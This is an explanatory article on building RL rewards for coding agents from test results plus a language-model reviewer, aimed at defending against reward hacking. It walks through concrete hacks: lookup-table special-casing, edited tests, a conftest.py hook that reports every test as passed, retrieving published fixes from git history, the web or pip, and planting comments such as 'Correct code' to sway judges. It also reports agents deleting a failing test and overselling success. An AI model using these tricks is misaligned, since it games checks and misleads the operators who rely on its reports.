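# Combining test results with model review of code changes as a training reward

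## Why passing tests is not enough, and what a reviewer adds

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase by opening files, running commands and editing code. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring program gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from tests, which are short programs that run the changed code and compare its output with the expected output. Tests take little compute to run, but they check only the cases their writers included, so a change can pass all of them without doing what the operator (whoever set the task) wanted. Some developers therefore add a second language model, the reviewer, which reads the change and gives a verdict on it. A combined reward is computed from both the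 test result and the verdict. It is meant to reflect the operator's wishes more closely than the test result alone, but there is a risk that the model in training learns to satisfy the reviewer instead of the operator.

### The training loop

Many training tasks come from the history of open-source projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts from a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) that fixed a reported issue. The pipeline separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and then checks that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

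The policy is the model being trained. It receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository in a sandbox. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy can run any shell command, search the repository, replace a range of lines in a file, and call a submit command to end the attempt. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including its commands, opened files, outputs and edits. The diff is the set of lines that the attempt adds, removes or alters in the codebase.

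Scoring usually depends only on the diff. The training system in *Li²SAO* (2026) starts a fresh container, resets the repository, applies the diff, restores the protected test files and runs the tests. These tests fall into two sets, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains. The first set fails before the fix and passes afterwards if the issue is resolved, while the second passes both before and after if nothing else broke. The test reward is 1 if every test in both sets passes and 0 otherwise. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) likewise rewards only diffs that pass all the tests, with no added signal about how the policy produced them.

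Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), turns these rewards into an update of the model. The policy attempts the same task several times (16 times per question for DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*), and each attempt in the group receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each step. Some later variants change the formula but still compare attempts within the group. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, for example, that Dr. GRPO drops the division. *RePO* (2025) points out that if every attempt in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and there is no learning signal.

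### Four changes that pass the same tests

Suppose the task is to write `parse_duration`, which should turn a string of hours, minutes and seconds, such as 1h30m, into a number of seconds. The repository has three tests, which the policy can read.

```python
def test_hours_and_minutes():
    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400

def test_minutes():
    assert parse_duration("45m") == 2700

def test_hours():
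    assert parse_duration("2h") == 7200
```

An honest solution finds each number with its unit and adds up the results:

```python
import re
UNITS = {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}

def parse_duration(text):
    parts = re.findall(r"(\d+)([hms])", text)
    return sum(int(n) * UNITS[u] for n, u in parts)
```

A lookup table of the tested strings passes as well:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    return {"1h30m": 5400, "45m": 2700, "2h": 7200}[text]
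```

This is special-casing, where code gives right answers for the tested inputs without solving the general problem. The function crashes when given "3h". The Qwen team calls this fault "visible-test overfitting". The term includes code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings or test file names.

Another attempt handles a single unit only, so that "1h30m" raises an error, and then changes the test that would have exposed this:

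```diff
 # durations.py
+def parse_duration(text):
+    return int(text[:-1]) * {"h": 3600, "m": 60, "s": 1}[text[-1]]

 # test_durations.py
 def test_hours_and_minutes():
-    assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400
+    assert parse_duration("90m") == 5400
```

Test tampering means making tests pass by editing, skipping or overriding them or the code that runs them. The edit above earns a reward only if the training system runs the tests as the attempt left them. The *Li²SAO* procedure would restore the old line, and the change would fail. Not every edit to a test file is tampering, and an agent that adds a test for "3h20s" has helped the operator. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined successful diffs from 18 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks drawn from real issues, and found that 81.5% of them edited a test file.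 Much of this work was useful. When the researchers planted small bugs in the finished code, the agents' added tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the older regression tests in the same files.

The last of the four attempts contains the honest parser, line for line, and also reworks a module that retries network requests. One excerpt is enough:

```diff
 # retry.py
     except TimeoutError:
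-        raise
+        return None
```

An edit can make a request that times out return nothing where it used to raise an error, and if no test covers timeouts, all the tests still pass. If the task neither asked for nor needs the edit, it is an off-task change. It is hard to say how common off-task changes are, because tests are a poor guide to what a task needs. Goel and colleagues reverted each block of changed code on its own and reran the tests. On average, the tests still passed without 11% of the blocks in an agent's diff, and 89% of the unneeded blocks that the researchers probed further changed the program's behaviour. Human developers did slightly worse on this measure, with 86.4% of their blocks needed to pass the tests, against 88.7% for the agents. A stronger check, which used the developer's diff as a guide, put the agents 4.5 percentage points behind the developers. A block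 that isn't needed to pass the tests may still be useful to the operator, so the 11% is better read as an upper limit on off-task code than as a count of it.

All four attempts receive a test reward of 1. If the group contains only these four, each advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task under GRPO. If the group also includes a failed attempt, the mean reward falls to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The failed attempt then has an advantage of −2 and each of the other four has +0.5, so the update reinforces the lookup table as much as the real parser.

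The intent gap is the difference between what a reward accepts and what the operator wanted. Its most discussed form is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the task as intended. The lookup table and the edited test are both examples. The attempt that rewrote the retry module is a less clear case, because it did the task well but included other changes that an operator would object to. A reviewer that looks only for cheating would therefore miss part of the intent gap. The Qwen team goes further and calls every verifier a proxy for human intent.

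METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing changes that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after comments. Newer agents may do better. Still, a reward based on tests alone would score all of those changes as equally good and miss much of what maintainers care about.

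### False passes and false failures

Tests can accept a change that does not do the task (a false pass) or reject one that does (a false failure).

Wrong code can pass tests without any cheating. A parser whose author forgot about seconds would pass all three tests above, since none of them contains an "s". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from Django, a Python web framework. The task was to hand a database password to another program through a setting that must be a string. The original test tried only string passwords, so 25 diffs that didn't convert the password to a string still passed. The researchers wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 previously passing diffs from the 30 top-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 diffs (19.78%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

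That figure depends on the stronger tests being fair, and fair tests are hard to write. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 in which its new tests required some peculiarity of the original fix. The team revised or removed those tests, so the count of rejected diffs depends on how thorough that revision was.

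Tests of that sort produce false failures. A fourth test for the duration parser might require that "abc" raise an error with the message "bad duration: abc". The task doesn't specify how to handle malformed input, so the honest parser, which returns 0 for it, would fail. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django issue that requires only that a date field stop crashing on very large numbers, while the test requires the exact string "0-0-0" in return. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. Such failures occur because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* observes, developers write the tests in a pull request to validate one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

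Estimates of how often tests reject correct work vary with the sample. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports such tests in at least 59.4% of the problems audited, but the audit covered only the 27.6% of the benchmark that models often failed, where one would expect more bad tests. Aggarwal and Hu covered whole benchmarks. They had two language models compare each task's description with its tests, and counted the tests as too strict only when both models agreed. On tasks with known answers, the pair caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of those with sound tests. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

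A false failure is also harder to prove than a false pass, because a change that fails may simply be wrong, while a single wrong change that passes shows that the test is weak. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the strict tests and regraded 2,186 failed diffs, of which 61% now passed. Some of these may have passed because the loosened tests were too lax, since forced loosening of tests that neither model had flagged let 29% of failed diffs pass. The gap between 61% and 29% is better evidence than the 61% alone that many of the rejected changes were correct.

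In training, a test that no honest attempt can pass gives every attempt a 0, which wastes computing time. A test that some attempts pass by luck does more harm, because the update then rewards attempts for resembling a fix that the policy never saw.

### What the reviewer changes

A reviewer can read code that no test runs. The lookup table, the altered assertion and the rewritten retry module are all visible in the diff, and a competent human reader would spot each in seconds. In the simplest form of the combined reward, an attempt gets its test reward unless the reviewer flags it, and a flag lowers that reward, possibly to zero. If the reviewer flags the three faulty attempts that passed in the group of five, and the training system sets their rewards to 0, only the honest parser keeps its reward of 1. Its advantage rises from +0.5 to +2, and every other attempt has an advantage of −0.5.

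A reviewer that can only lower the reward cannot correct false failures. The honest parser that failed the "abc" test already has a reward of 0, and the reviewer cannot raise it. Overly strict tests have to be dealt with earlier, by repairing them or leaving the task out. The reviewer can also create false failures. If it mistakes an honest parser's table of units for a lookup table of answers and flags the attempt, good work that passed the tests scores 0. A combined reward therefore removes false passes but adds some false failures, and whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewer is right.

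Developers came to favour test rewards partly because learned judges had proved unreliable, which is a reason for caution about adding a reviewer. *DeepSeek-R1* rewarded competition code by running it against fixed test cases and used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, on the ground that policies learn to hack such models in large-scale training. For general requests, which have no tests, its developers used reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, and warned that more steps might lead to reward hacking. This warning applies only partly to code review, because those models scored whole answers for qualities such as helpfulness, while a reviewer can answer narrow questions about a diff and is used alongside tests. But a reviewer is still a model whose mistakes a policy can find, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating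 Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports policies that learned to evade one. The design's value depends on whether the reviewer closes the intent gap or only gives the policy a second thing to game.

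## What to settle by rule before asking a model

A policy can learn to fool a reviewer only on questions that the reviewer decides. Rules written in ordinary code can prevent or detect several of the faults that tests miss, and their results don't depend on how convincing a diff looks. It makes sense to apply these rules first and use the reviewer only for questions that rules can't settle. The rules below cover scoring first, then what the policy can access while it works. All of them have gaps, and most can reject honest work.

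### Protecting the tests

The scoring script should restore the original test files before it runs them, as in *Li²SAO* and in *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a mix of agent tasks. This undoes direct edits to the tests, such as the altered "1h30m" assertion, but it misses tampering through files that aren't on the restore list. The Python test runner pytest, for example, automatically loads any file named `conftest.py` in the test folder, and a policy could add this one:

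```python
# conftest.py, a new file
import pytest

@pytest.hookimpl(hookwrapper=True)
def pytest_runtest_makereport(item, call):
    report = (yield).get_result()
    report.outcome = "passed"
```

This file makes pytest report every test as passed, even though the original test files are intact. The script therefore has to delete new files like it and restore the configuration files as well.

Restoring the tests can also reject honest work. Suppose the task is to make `parse_duration` return minutes instead of seconds. The old assertions are now wrong, and the policy is right to update them. If the script restores the tests from before the task, every correct attempt fails, so it should install the tests that came with the developers' own fix instead. Other tasks consist only of writing new tests, which restoring would delete. Code can still score these tasks by running the policy's tests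 on a correct version of the program, where they should all pass, and on a broken version, where at least one should fail.

Besides editing test files, a policy with shell access may be able to replace the test runner, overwrite the file that records the result, or leave a process running that changes files later. Running the tests outside the agent's sandbox prevents all of this. *Truthgate* (2026) describes a setup in which the host computer stops the agent's container, takes a snapshot of its files, and runs the tests on the snapshot. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that an agent built to exploit flaws in scoring got about 100% on six of eight well-known benchmarks without solving a task. The researchers blamed a general failure of isolation. If only the diff reaches the scoring machine, an honest attempt that depends on a package the policy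 installed in its sandbox will fail, so the task description should state what will be scored.

Wherever the tests run, the policy's code still has to run with them, so it can detect them. *SWE-fficiency* (2025), a benchmark on making real programs faster, found diffs that sped up a program only when they detected that it was being timed. Its developers wrote a check that parses the changed code and looks for calls to functions on a forbidden list. This catches one kind of special-casing without a model. It can't find a lookup table, which calls no forbidden functions, and a similar check in general use would wrongly flag debugging tools that legitimately inspect their caller.

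*Truthgate* gives some evidence of how models cheat when they can't change the tests. It used programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. In its trials of three Claude 5.5 models, every cheat that arose naturally was special-casing in the solution itself.

Hidden tests are the main rule-based defence against special-casing. If the policy sees the three duration tests but the scoring script also tries "3h20s", the lookup table fails. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that hiding the checks makes a difference. Rajan had a language model attack 62 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line work, once with only the agent's view and once with the checking program visible. The model got an undeserved pass on two tasks, and only when it had read the checker.

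Hidden tests miss any case their writer forgot. Hiding a test also does more harm if the test is too strict. If a test requires the exact message "bad duration: abc", a policy that can read the test can comply, but one that can't will probably fail however good its parser is. A developer should therefore check hidden tests against the task description before using them.

### Keeping the published fix out of reach

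Another weakness of tasks built from old pull requests is that the answer already exists. A policy that finds the developers' fix and copies it gets the reward without solving the problem. A reviewer that reads only the diff has almost no chance of noticing, because the copied code is a correct fix. Preventing copying therefore matters more than preventing lookup tables.

A model can sometimes find the answer in the repository itself. Git, the program that most projects use to track versions, stores each saved version as a commit. Resetting a repository to the commit before the fix doesn't delete the later ones. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, a model in training jumped 20% on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%, which would have topped the leaderboard.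 It had learned to search the repository's history for the commit that fixed the issue.

Deleting branches and tags isn't enough to remove later commits, because Git keeps the underlying data until a clean-up command prunes it, and also logs where each branch used to point. Whoever builds the task has to clear that log and prune the data immediately. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how his team at Cursor, which makes a code editor, instead deleted the whole history, gave the agent a new repository with a single commit, and restored the original only for scoring. This is harder to get wrong, but it also removes the older history, which programmers read to learn why a line of code exists. Neither approach removes copies of the code stored outside Git. The *Maco-RL* team found its model taking finished functions from a build folder, so the team removed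 build products, installed copies of the project and parallel source folders.

The internet is a larger leak. Jain had a language model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of them the agent found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it searched the history. When the history was sealed and network access was limited to listed package registries, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. These drops combine the effects of both measures, and some of the loss may come from honest look-ups the agents could no longer make.

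Cutting off network access entirely is often impractical. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) calls it unreasonable for training, because agents need the network to install packages and read documentation. The model's developers had removed branches, tags and links to the online repository, but late in training the policy learned to reconnect to GitHub or download the code again. They then blocked any command containing both a repository link and a word such as git, curl or wget, and told the agent why. After reading trajectories by hand, they reported that the hacks had almost disappeared.

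A rule like that covers only the routes its writer thought of. Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub in their sandbox and then saw an agent try `pip download astropy==4.3`, which fetches another release of the project from a package registry. The command contains no repository link and none of the three words. Jain's list of permitted registries would have the same gap unless it excluded the project under repair. Blocking GitHub also interfered with parts of Poolside's own set-up and scoring that needed it, and with agents trying to read the source of a library the project depends on. Some tasks need network access, such as one that begins by downloading a video.

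In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of cutting network access once later commits had been removed. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and had three language models vote on whether each trajectory contained a shortcut. Depending on the model, 36% to 72% of attempts solved the task with the help of a shortcut when the network was available, compared with 15% to 26% when it was not. The share of attempts in which the agent tried a shortcut changed little, staying between 59% and 91%. These figures rest on the judging models' votes, although people who checked a sample agreed with them on 87.8% of the tries and 82.3% of the successes.

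Some shortcuts remained after the cut because a model may remember the fix from its training data, which no sandbox can prevent. An instruction changed behaviour more. When Ludwig and colleagues told the agents to build their own solution and listed the forbidden sources, the share of attempts in which agents tried a shortcut fell to between 9% and 14%. Adams and colleagues found that a similar instruction had a smaller effect in early tests on a checkpoint especially prone to hacking, reducing cheating but not stopping it. An instruction is a weak safeguard during training, since a policy that gains reward by ignoring it can learn to do so. It is still worth including because it defines what counts as cheating, which makes a later penalty fair.

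### Listing edits to protected paths

After an attempt, a short script can compare the diff with a list of protected paths, such as test files, test settings and build scripts, and report every edit to them, whatever justification the policy gives in its comments.

The list shouldn't set the reward by itself. A rule that gave zero reward for any edit to a test file would penalize most of the successful diffs that Goel and colleagues studied. Code can narrow the list by separating new tests from changes to existing ones and by marking deleted assertions or new instructions to skip a test, but it can't determine whether the task called for the change. The edit from 5400 to 90 is right in the version of the task that switches from seconds to minutes, but it would be tampering in the original task.

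A list like this works better for directing the reviewer's attention. Zhipu AI used a similar approach when training its GLM-5.2 model, which had learned to download solutions and hunt for hidden test files. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a rule-based filter first picked out suspicious actions and a language-model judge then checked them. A judge used this way checks only what the filter flags, so it can't catch anything the filter misses. A filter on protected paths would miss special-casing in an ordinary source file or the unrequested edit to `retry.py`, so the reviewer should receive the whole diff with the list attached.

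### What execution can decide

Rules can also check the tests themselves, and Rajan's audit shows how much is lost by relying on a model's opinion instead of running the code. In its main experiment, a language model wrote patches meant to pass the existing tests of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified without properly fixing the issue. Rajan ran each patch against the tests, then ran those that passed alongside the developers' correct patch to compare their behavior. On 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. A stronger attacker raised this to 32.0% without help and to 57.8% when it saw 30 lines of the correct patch.

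The comparison with the correct patch turned out to be necessary. Rajan counted 14 exploitable tasks in the first version of the paper, from June 2026, but on three of them the supposed exploit was the correct fix, which left 11.

To repair the weak tests, a language model next wrote new ones meant to reject the bad patches. Rajan ran them on the correct patch, which any fair test must accept. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. One checked that a Django function decodes special characters, though the function is meant to encode them. In training, such a test would fail correct code.

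A language-model judge also read the new tests and decided whether each would block the bad patch it was aimed at. Over four runs it answered "blocks" 92 times. In 31 of these cases Rajan couldn't check the answer, for example because the patch no longer applied. That left 61 verdicts that execution could decide, and 30 of them were wrong:

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Verdicts |
|---|---|
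| It accepted the correct patch and rejected the bad one, as the judge had predicted | 31 |
| It rejected the correct patch | 14 |
| It accepted both patches and so blocked nothing | 16 |

It helped to run the tests on the correct patch before judging and discard any that failed, but 16 of the 42 remaining checkable verdicts were still wrong. These errors add up over a whole repair. In the run that gives the cleanest comparison, the judge rated 7 of 8 exploitable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. Rajan's June version reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired based on such verdicts, and he corrected the claim after running the tests.

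The samples are small, and the 49 tasks come from only two repositories. One family of models did the attacking, test-writing and judging. The figure of 30 in 61 does not estimate how often a reviewer errs on a diff, because predicting what a test will do is a different task from recognising a lookup table. It does support the rule that anything that can be checked by running code should not be left to a model's opinion. Rajan later used the same kind of repair on a much larger scale, with execution at each step, and produced tests that accepted the correct patch and rejected the bad one for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public set of training data.

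Execution also has a limit, because it can show that an attempt behaves differently from the correct fix but not whether the difference matters. In an earlier part of that work, Rajan ran 873 rewarded attempts from the same data beside the correct fix, and 19.4% gave a different answer on a case that the issue described. Two sound fixes may handle a case differently, so a language model reviewed the differences and classified 6.9% of the attempts as wrong fixes. Other model reviews gave between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labelled the cases.

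### Searching where there is nothing to find

A policy may still look for the answer even when good isolation prevents it from obtaining it. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM) and ran each model three times per task. The sandbox had no network, no later commits and no leftover Git data, and the agents could read the code but not change it. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer.

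Gui sorts the attempts into three levels. At the lowest, an agent looks for later commits on other branches or queries the online repository for the fix. At the next, it searches Git's internal storage for commits that no branch refers to. At the highest, it scans the whole disk for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests. On a Linux networking task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks are often built by copying a repository at an old commit, and that the fix might still be in the data. It then tried all three levels, found nothing, and went back to the task. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, as its only recorded match was a query about installed packages, which Gui considers ordinary work on that task because it involved a broken build.

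That exception points to a problem with the counts, because commands that list installed libraries, for example, fall in Gui's most serious category but can also be part of honest debugging. Gui's explanation is that models pick up the habit from training environments that leak answers. This is plausible and fits what happened at Poolside, but the study doesn't test it, because it compares finished models whose training histories are unknown.

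Training can reinforce a search for the fix even when the search fails. If the agent then solves the task honestly, it gets the full test reward, and GRPO makes the text of the whole attempt more likely, including the search. The agent may then search again in a sandbox where the fix has leaked. A rule could penalise particular commands, but the same command can serve different purposes. Gui treats `git log --all`, which lists commits on every branch, as normal practice unless the agent is looking for the fix. Adams and colleagues describe an agent that found a small program on its author's website and used it as inspiration for a related task, which they were unwilling to call cheating. Telling these cases apart requires reading the trajectory to judge what the agent was trying to do.

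The table sets out the resulting division of work.

| Fault | What rules settle | What remains for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Test tampering | Restored files and scoring outside the sandbox undo edits to the tests and the test runner | Whether the task called for a listed change to an existing test |
| Special-casing | Hidden tests reject code that handles only the visible cases, and a code check finds known ways of detecting a test | Lookup tables and narrow branches that the hidden tests don't expose |
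| Copying the published fix | Pruned history and a restricted network close the known routes | Whether a search was aimed at the fix, and whether code came from memory |
| Wrong or partial fix | Running the diff beside a correct fix shows where they behave differently | Whether a difference is a fault or a valid choice |
| Poor tests, where the task asks for tests | Running them on correct and broken code shows whether they can tell the two apart | Whether they check what the task describes |
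| Off-task change | A list of changed files shows where the edits are | Whether the task needs each edit |

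## What the reviewer reads and which questions it answers

The reviewer answers questions that the rules don't answer, and how well it does this depends on what it reads and how the developer words the questions. A reviewer that reads more can find more faults, but the policy writes much of the additional text and can learn to write whatever wins approval.

### Four choices of input

Reviewing the diff alone takes the least compute. In the duration example, the diff is only a few lines long but shows the lookup table, the altered assertion and the new `return None` in `retry.py`. It doesn't show what the operator asked for. Replacing 5400 with 90 in a test looks the same whether the task was to write the parser or to switch it to minutes, and a change to `retry.py` might be exactly what the operator wanted in another task. Because the policy wrote every added line, the reviewer still reads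 the policy's comments, variable names and strings, but not its plans and explanations.

Adding the task text and the surrounding code removes most of this guesswork. The reviewer can then judge whether an edit was called for and whether the new code fits the functions that call it. The added text comes from the operator and the existing repository, so it gives the policy no new way to address the reviewer. But it makes the input longer, and choosing which code to include takes work because a change can affect code far from the lines it touches.

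In *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked advanced language models to verify diffs without running them. The models missed subtle incompatibilities because they hadn't seen the code that the diffs depended on. The researchers then trained a verifier, R4P, which reads an issue together with four candidate diffs and identifies the ones that resolve it. Reading the candidates together makes up for some of the missing context, because one diff may edit a function that another overlooked. On diffs from SWE-bench Verified, R4P was right 72.2% of the time and took about a second per diff, roughly 50 times faster than running the tests.

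R4P would fit easily into GRPO, which already produces several attempts at each task for it to compare. Its accuracy is less informative here because SWE-bench Verified uses tests to decide which diffs are correct. A combined reward already includes the test result, so it needs a reviewer that is right when the tests are wrong, and agreement with tests doesn't measure that. Comparing candidates could also backfire if most attempts in a group share a shortcut, since the shortcut would then look normal. Still, a verdict reached without running the code evidently carries enough information to train on. Xu and colleagues used R4P as the only reward in training an agent built on Qwen3-32B, and the trained agent solved 26.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which they report as a 10.0% improvement over the original model.

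Of these inputs, only the full trajectory reliably reveals when the policy copied the published fix, but it is many times longer than the diff, and much of it is the policy's own prose. Another drawback, according to Xu and colleagues, is that a verifier trained on one agent's trajectories becomes tied to how that agent works and transfers poorly to others. A developer can limit the policy's influence on the reviewer by keeping only the commands and their outputs, although a command can also print a persuasive message. Whether to include the chain of thought is a separate decision, because a policy that loses reward for what it writes there may learn to leave that content out.

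The trajectory gives the reviewer limited help in spotting off-task changes, because knowing when the agent wrote a block of code rarely shows whether the task needed it. Goel and colleagues traced 3,987 code blocks that the tests didn't need back to the step in which the agent wrote each one. The agents wrote 83% of them as part of the fix itself, and only 154 while exploring the code, reproducing the bug or trying things out. Leftover debugging code is therefore rare in successful diffs.

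The fourth option is a reviewer that can run commands. It could call `parse_duration("3h")` on the lookup table and see it crash, which is better evidence than reading the code. Each review then needs a sandbox and several rounds of model output, and Xu and colleagues argue that a verifier that searches a whole repository is as slow as the agent that wrote the diff. The policy's code also runs during the review, so whatever it prints becomes part of the reviewer's input.

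Asking the reviewer to think up test cases is a poor substitute for running tests. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang et al., 2025) tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. The judge became only modestly harder to mislead, and its accuracy on unaltered code fell from 71.6% to 66.75%.

For most training runs, it is reasonable to give the reviewer the diff, the task text and the surrounding code for every attempt. A separate check can search the list of commands for signs of copying, and the training system can run code when a verdict depends on a specific input.

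### Why comments and summaries may need to go

A code comment can change a judge's verdict even though it doesn't change what the code does. Moon and colleagues collected 200 competition problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one wrong human solution to each problem. They removed the existing comments, then made one superficial change at a time. Adding the comment "Correct code" made judges accept more wrong solutions, and adding comments that misdescribed the task made them reject more correct ones. The table gives the judges' accuracy on the Python problems.

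| Judge | Wrong code, before and after "Correct code" | Correct code, before and after a misleading task comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% → 51.0% | 84.7% → 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% → 51.8% | 79.7% → 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% → 65.3% | 64.2% → 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% → 58.1% | 49.0% → 24.5% |

These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may be harder to sway. But the researchers used fixed phrases, while a policy in training makes thousands of attempts and gets a higher reward whenever some wording works.

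A short program can strip comments from the diff before the reviewer sees it, but it needs exceptions. In Python, `# type: ignore` makes a type checker skip a line, so removing it would hide a weakened check from the reviewer. Comments also need to stay when the task is to write documentation. Stripping also removes honest explanations, such as a note that a test changed because the function now returns minutes. That loss is small if the reviewer has the task text, which is a more reliable source for what the function should return than the policy's comment.

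Other superficial features remain after the stripping. Replacing variable names with long random strings made most judges more lenient. Adding eight functions that the program never called cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on wrong code from 63.5% to 46.65%. But a reviewer that checks whether the task needed each block of code should catch unused functions.

The developer's wording of the prompt can also bias the verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code fixed and changed only the prompt. Adding distracting text to the prompt lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy on test-writing tasks from 77.46% to 62.51%. Their judges chose between two candidates, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a yes/no question about one diff. The result is still a good reason to keep the prompt neutral. For example, the list of edits to protected paths should have a heading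 such as "changed test files" rather than "suspicious edits", which suggests the answer.

An agent's closing summary is riskier still, because its whole purpose is to describe the agent's work to someone. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying AI systems, measured how often coding agents mislead their users in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports on 8,600 real sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. A language-model judge looked for two behaviours. Overselling means making false or overconfident claims of success. Monitor evasion means weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code into the main branch without authorisation. Not every unauthorised action counts as monitor evasion.

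| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The judge called a case severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, so these figures exclude milder exaggeration. In one session, an agent converting a set of integration tests deleted one that kept failing and then marked the conversion as complete. The low rates come from everyday use, where nothing rewards the agent for convincing a judge, so they are weak evidence that summaries are mostly safe to read. The gap between the two collections shows how much the rate depends on the setting.

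Leaving out the summary keeps it from influencing the verdict on the code, but then nothing penalises a false summary. A developer who cares about honest reporting can check the summary in a separate call, which compares it with the diff and the command outputs and doesn't affect the verdict on the code.

### A question for each fault

A vague question such as "is this change acceptable?" leaves the reviewer to invent its own standard. More specific questions make the standard explicit and mistakes easier to find.

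For an edit to an existing test, the reviewer needs to answer two questions:

- Did the task require this edit?
- Does the edit weaken a check, for example by skipping it, loosening a comparison, or replacing an input that the code can't handle?

An edit is tampering only if it weakens a check and the task didn't require it. The reviewer has to consider both conditions to avoid flagging an agent that tightened an old assertion without needing to, or one that deleted tests for a feature the operator wanted removed.

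For special-casing, the main question is whether the code would work on inputs the tests don't contain. The reviewer should have to name such an input, the output the task text implies, and what the code would do instead. For the lookup table, it could name "3h", which should give 10800 but raises an error. The training system can then run that call to check the reviewer's claim.

Code with an ordinary bug, such as forgetting about seconds, fails the same check even though it wasn't written to match the tests. To distinguish ordinary bugs from code written to match the tests, the reviewer also answers whether the code stores or branches on values that appear in the tests. The operator may want to lower the reward in both cases, but a developer who wants to know whether the policy is learning to cheat needs to count them separately.

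To judge scope, the reviewer checks whether the request asks for or needs each changed block in the diff. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) treats an edit outside the target functions as mechanically required if it adds an import that those functions use, a helper that they call or a type that they refer to. It labels a block as an extra edit only if the block fails this test and has no counterpart in the human developer's change. A reviewer can follow the same logic by writing beside each block either the phrase in the task that asks for it or the other block that depends on it, and marking any block with neither as off-task.

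A verdict then needs to include the fault, a quoted line and a confidence. A competent reviewer might return the following verdicts for the four duration-parser attempts. The confidence values are made up for illustration.

| Attempt | Fault | Quoted line | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest parser | None | None | 0.95 |
| Lookup table | Special-casing | `return {"1h30m": 5400, "45m": 2700, "2h": 7200}[text]` | 0.98 |
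| One-unit parser with edited test | Test tampering | `- assert parse_duration("1h30m") == 5400` | 0.97 |
| Honest parser with retry edit | Off-task change | `+ return None` | 0.90 |

Asking the reviewer for a failing input helps keep it from wrongly flagging the honest parser's table of units, because the parser correctly returns 10820 for "3h20s". The edit to the test is tampering because the task didn't call for it and "90m" is an easier input than "1h30m". The reviewer flags the retry edit because the task never mentions network requests and the parser doesn't use the retry module.

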